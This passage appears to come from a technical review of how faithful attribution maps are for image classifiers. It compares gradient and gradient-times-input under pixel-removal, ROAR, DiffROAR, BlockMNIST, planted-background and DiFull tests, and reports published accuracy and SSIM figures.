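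Summing signed scores can also hide an effect. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports that gradient-based scores for sales promotions could cancel to nearly zero, making it look as if the model ignored promotions when it didn't.

Every method that Ancona and colleagues tested with Sensitivity-n includes the multiplier, so they did not compare the gradient alone with gradient times input. The linear example suggests that such a comparison would have been lopsided, especially because they scaled their images to the range −1 to 1.

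### Images unlike the training data

A common objection to removal tests is that the network was not trained on photographs with thousands of missing pixels, so its output may change because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the pixels were important. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on images damaged in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. Most of the loss was therefore due to the unfamiliarity of the images, since the remaining 10% of the pixels still contained enough information to classify most photographs.

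Researchers have tried less disruptive ways to remove pixels. Blurring a region keeps its overall colour but can favour maps of edges, as it may have done in the removal test by Binder and colleagues. Infilling replaces a patch with plausible content given its surroundings. Ancona and colleagues considered a version that averages over many possible contents, but decided against it because it is extremely slow, works only where neighbouring inputs are strongly related, and improves only marginally on a fixed baseline.

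Hooker and colleagues test the scores by retraining, in a method they call ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They score the pixels of every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring pixels in each image with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the highest-scoring pixels were the informative ones, the new network should have low accuracy.

They checked the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. They deliberately ranked the useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed inputs, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed all the useless inputs, which were 75% of the total, and started removing the informative ones.

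The main experiments used ImageNet and two narrower datasets, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). The table gives the percent accuracy after 90% of the pixels were removed, averaged over five networks. Lower accuracy is better.

| Ranking of the pixels | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 | 63.53 |
| Edge filter | 44.33 | 69.58 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 | 66.75 |
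| Integrated gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 | 68.20 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared with the gradient | 12.40 | 8.34 | 11.09 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared with integrated gradients | 14.93 | 27.81 | 29.41 |

The gradient and integrated gradients both did worse than random rankings and an edge filter, which don't use the model. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores from 15 noisy copies of an image and averages them, did far better.

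Hooker and colleagues did not test gradient-times-input in ROAR, so integrated gradients is the nearest available comparison, and they warn against assuming that ROAR's results apply to other methods. The gradient did better than integrated gradients on all three datasets, by between 1.5 and 4.2 percentage points, and also when SmoothGrad-Squared was applied to both. The removal identity doesn't apply here because ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, not how the original network's output changes. Hooker and colleagues also used a black baseline for integrated gradients but filled removed pixels with the average colour, so a black pixel scored zero even though replacing it would have changed the image.

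Keeping the signs of the scores was a disadvantage in this test because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from the most positive score to the most negative. This left the image with strong evidence against the class, which the new network could use. When they squared the scores first, so that only magnitudes counted, the gradient and integrated gradients did slightly better than random.

After retraining, the network being tested is no longer the one that the map explains. If two groups of pixels carry the same information, removing one of them may not lower the accuracy, even if the original network relied on it. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. The study required 2,700 networks, five for each of 540 altered datasets, which would be impractical for a large language model.

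Changes to a map that have nothing to do with the model can also improve its ROAR score. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished maps without using the model or the data. This can't add information about the model, yet it often improved the score. They trace the improvement to ROAR's bias toward blurry maps, which they also found in a variant called ROAD.

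An earlier experiment suggests the same. On CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that removing pixels in the order integrated gradients ranked them had no effect on accuracy until 70% were gone. Two methods with smooth maps did best, and the paper's own method matched them once its maps were smoothed too. Smoothness may also explain part of SmoothGrad-Squared's success, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared tends to remove whole objects, while the simpler methods remove scattered pixels.

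### Keeping the highest or the lowest scores

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) introduces a variant of ROAR called DiffROAR. It trains one network on images that keep only the highest-scoring pixels and another on images that keep only the lowest-scoring ones, then subtracts the second accuracy from the first. Both networks train on equally damaged images, so the difference should be positive if high scores mark the more useful pixels. Replacing the removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros didn't change the findings.

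The scores were gradient magnitudes. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful than those with the smallest when images kept less than about 40% of their pixels. Networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes designed to cause errors, did much better. In three other image classifiers, with 20% of the pixels kept, the advantage of the largest-gradient pixels over the smallest-gradient ones was about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training, and about 15 after adversarial training. How informative a gradient map is therefore depends partly on how the network was trained.

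DiffROAR didn't test gradient-times-input either, but one experiment multiplied each gradient by only the sign of its input. On an ordinary ResNet18, these scores did better than gradient magnitude when the images kept less than half of their pixels. The gain can't come from pixel brightness, since the scores don't include it.

The paper also introduced a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which the useful part of each image is known. Each image consists of two blocks stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a square pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and their predictions almost never changed when every pixel of the pattern block was set to zero.

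Gradient maps of ordinary networks nevertheless highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always in the top block, they highlighted only the digit. The paper's explanation, which it calls feature leakage, is that the network is sensitive to digit-like changes in the other block because a digit could have appeared there. Highlighting both blocks is correct for a marginal attribution, since drawing a digit over the pattern could change the output, but it misleads someone who wants to know which part of this particular image led to the prediction.

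Multiplying by the input doesn't reliably solve the problem. Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and even occlusion also highlighted the pattern. Its lines aren't black, so multiplying by the input doesn't set their scores to zero. The test doesn't fully establish what the correct scores are, though, because a class score can change without changing the predicted class.

Multiplying the gradient by the input would completely solve the problem in the paper's simplest version of the task. Each example has ten inputs. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which gives the label, and all the others are 0. A trained network with one hidden layer had equally large gradients for all five inputs where the signal can appear, and none for the rest.

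| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 | Places 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, up to a constant factor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient shows which features the network has learned to respond to, and multiplying it by the input shows where those features occur in the input. This works because zero means absence here, as it does for the missing letters in a DNA sequence.

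### Planted faults

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the maps revealed faults deliberately built into image classifiers. In one experiment, every bird in the training images was in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then classified backgrounds without any animal with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned to use the background.

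A good map should therefore mark the background. The researchers compared the maps for 190 images with two reference maps. One marks the whole background evenly, and the other weights the background by the scores the same method gives it when no animal is present. They also compared a clothing-trained network's maps of Fashion MNIST pictures with other networks' maps of the same pictures.

| Comparison | Gradient | Gradient-times-input |
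|---|---|---|
| Planted background, even reference (SSIM, higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Planted background, weighted reference (SSIM, higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Clothing network and digit network (SSIM) | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Clothing network and ImageNet network (SSIM) | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Either pair of networks (rank correlation) | about 0 | about 0 |

Gradient times input had a clear lead only on the even reference. Some of that lead could come from brightness, because multiplying by the input strengthens the scores of a bright sky. On the weighted reference, the difference of 0.02 is about the size of the statistical uncertainty, and the comparison is less direct because each method has its own reference.

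The maps from different networks looked alike by SSIM even without the input multiplier, but their pixel rankings were unrelated. The randomization tests showed the same split between appearance and ranking. The unrelated rankings also cast doubt on the paper's formula for gradient-times-input, which multiplies the input by the absolute gradient. With that formula, shared black pixels would produce a clearly positive rank correlation, so the near-zero figures suggest that the calculation kept the gradient's signs.

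Mislabelled training images were harder to detect. For each one, the researchers compared the map from a network that had learned the wrong label with the map from one that had learned the right label. The two maps were similar for every method, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99, so neither the gradient nor gradient-times-input clearly revealed the wrong label.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend the model. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. This suggests that the gradient maps were more useful for spotting this fault, but the ratings for the faulty model varied widely.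 For the other faults, participants relied mainly on wrong predictions rather than on the maps.

### Disconnected pictures

Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arrange four photographs in a square and alter the network so that its output for each photograph's class can depend only on that photograph. Any attribution score elsewhere in the square must then be wrong, so the test, called DiFull, doesn't require guessing what the network uses. They ran it on VGG11 and ResNet18, with 2,000 maps per method. Two of the photographs belong to the same class, which exposes methods that highlight typical features of a class whether or not the network used them.

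At the level of pixels, this test can't distinguish the gradient from its product with the input. If a pixel has no connection to a class score, its gradient is exactly 0, and so is the product, whatever the input. Integrated gradients also gives 0, because it averages gradients that are all 0. All three methods therefore pass by construction, which confirms that their attributions are consistent with the network's connections but doesn't show how they divide the score within the right photograph.

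Rao and colleagues also use an older version of the test, the Grid Pointing Game, in which the whole square can influence every class score. The result is the share of all positive scores that falls on the correct photograph, so scores spread evenly over the square give 25%. Multiplying by the input can change this share. Suppose a network has the same positive gradient at every pixel, and one photograph is three times as bright as the other three. The gradient assigns a quarter of the total to the bright photograph, and the product assigns half. With random placement, such differences average out over many squares, but they can still mislead someone who looks at a single map.
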